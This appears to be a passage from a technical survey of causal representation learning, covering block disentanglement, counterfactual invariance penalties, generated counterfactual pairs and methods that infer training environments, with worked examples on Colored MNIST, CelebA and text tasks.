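*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, October 2026) proposed recovering a block of hidden variables together instead of each one separately. The block consists of the m hidden variables that change in at least one environment. The method needs an undisturbed environment and at least m others that differ enough, and no variable outside the block may affect one inside it. A network can then learn m numbers that contain all the information in the block and nothing else. The variables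 within the block can remain mixed, like the size and state of repair of the house in the earlier example. ICP could treat the whole block as one candidate cause, but could not identify which variable in it matters.

Acartürk and colleagues tested their approach on simulated pictures of a robot arm with six joints. They first ran an existing type of method that recovers each joint separately and requires two matched interventions per joint, or 12 environments. Its typical error was between 7 and 27 degrees, depending on the joint. A supervised network trained on about 6,500 labelled poses did slightly better, with errors of 7 to 22 degrees, and with labels for every pose its errors were 2 to 6 degrees. (The unsupervised method also used 1,000 labelled poses to set the scale of each angle.)

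The next test of the block method used videos in which every joint could move at once, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The numbers set aside for the block explained 61% of the variation in the joints, compared with 23% without the method's penalty.

Pictures from real cameras seem to be much harder. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods, one from each of three main families, on data from a light tunnel. They controlled the lamp's three colours and the angles of two polarising filters, so they knew the true causes of every picture. None of the methods recovered these settings consistently. One method used 60,000 pictures from six environments, one undisturbed and five that each disturbed a different setting. Its score for recovering the settings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.29 on real pictures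 and 0.89 on simulated ones. The real pictures did contain enough information, since an ordinary supervised model could predict the settings from them. Gamella and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to noise in the real pictures, because the method assumes that the same settings always give exactly the same picture.

Such tests are rare on real images because they require knowing the true causes. *CausalVerse* (2025) reports that real image collections lack annotations of causal variables, so it uses computer-generated scenes.

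For text, researchers often begin with the numbers inside a language model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a method that compares these numbers for pairs of samples that differ in several unknown concepts, such as sentiment. In theory, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. The paper adds that in practice this depends on whether the method's assumptions hold.

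*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a related theorem for reward models, which score a language model's responses. Given enough variation between environments, the theorem separates the features that should affect the score from those that should not, though the relevant features can stay mixed with one another. The theorem also requires the relevant features to have the same distribution in every environment. This would not hold if, for example, one environment contained better responses than another.

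### Pairs that should get the same answer

Sometimes we know that an attribute should not affect the answer, even if we cannot list everything that should. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* makes this precise. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

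For example, a model that predicts whether readers will find a review helpful might have to give the same answer for "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!". With enough pairs like this, training can penalise the squared difference between the two predictions in each pair. This penalty needs no environment labels, but it protects only against attributes that somebody thought of.

Good pairs are hard to write, because changing the sentiment of a long review means changing much of its text. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* therefore also trains models without pairs, if the data record the attribute or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for sentiment. The penalty then depends on the causal direction:

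- If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of the attribute among cases with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, predictions must be independent of the attribute overall.

Using the wrong requirement can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model must predict whether a reviewer liked a film, and the attribute is the film's genre. Reviewers liked the film in 70% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews. The opinion causes the text, so a perfect model meets the first requirement. The second would make the model give the same share of positive answers for both genres. If the genres are equally common, it would then be wrong on at least 15% of reviews.

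Both requirements are weaker than counterfactual invariance, because they compare groups rather than individual texts. If changing the genre raised the model's score for half the reviews and lowered it for the other half, the effects could cancel out in the comparison. According to the paper, this gap is unavoidable without counterfactual examples.

The paper also proves a guarantee for new settings where the causal relations and the share of each label stay the same and only the accidental link between label and attribute changes. When the label causes the text, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any such predictor in the new setting. When the text causes the label, the guarantee requires further assumptions.

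In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to avoid choosing the causal direction in advance. Their method compares three stability requirements and gives the most weight to the one that a network can meet while still predicting well. It beat methods with a fixed requirement on Colored MNIST and also did well on three collections of real images. But it needs at least two labelled environments, which must differ in several ways for the data to distinguish between the requirements.

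Generative models have made pairs much easier to make. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) used an image-editing model to change the apparent gender of people in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The standard task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, so the prompts for people with blond hair had to state the hair colour, or the edit could change it too. An editing model may have learned the same misleading association as the classifier, so somebody has to check the pairs.

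For text, *UNMASK* (2026) finds misleading features and describes them in words. In a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, one such feature is a contrast between extreme words like "always" and "never". In one example about temples in Nepal, the system rewrote the sentences without this feature and three others, and they still contradicted each other.

*Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) makes artificial environments by replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences. It penalises differences between the representations of the original and the reworded text, so the two texts work as a pair. Such pairs can teach a model to ignore wording, but not topic or author, because those are the same in both texts.

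### When nobody recorded the environments

All of this matters more because most image and text collections lack good environment labels. People often gather images and text from many sources without recording where each item came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, add that labels may be hard to obtain or may raise privacy problems. Even when a collection records many details, such as the hospital and device that produced each scan, it is often unclear which details should define the environments.

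Creager and colleagues therefore infer the environments from the data. They train an ordinary classifier and split the training cases into two groups so that the classifier's output relates to the label as differently as possible in each. They then train a new model with IRM or a similar method, using the two groups as environments.

On Colored MNIST, the ordinary classifier relies mostly on colour. The most extreme split groups images by whether their colour matches the label, so colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. IRM did better with the inferred groups as environments than with the original environments. On pictures of water birds and land birds, the approach raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18% compared with ordinary training.

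This works best if the first classifier relies on the misleading feature. If colour in Colored MNIST matched the label less often than the digit does, the classifier would rely mostly on the digit. The split would then make the digit look unstable, and IRM would learn to ignore it. The groups also depend on the label, which ICP does not allow, so ICP's limit on false causes would not hold for them.

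Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that learning stable features without environment labels is impossible unless we add assumptions or other information. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, for example, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. The pooled data would look the same if colour had been right 85% of the time in both environments, and the digit 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Colour would then be the stable feature, but we couldn't learn that from the pooled data. Lin and colleagues therefore infer the environments using extra information about each case, which for a photograph might be when or where it was taken.
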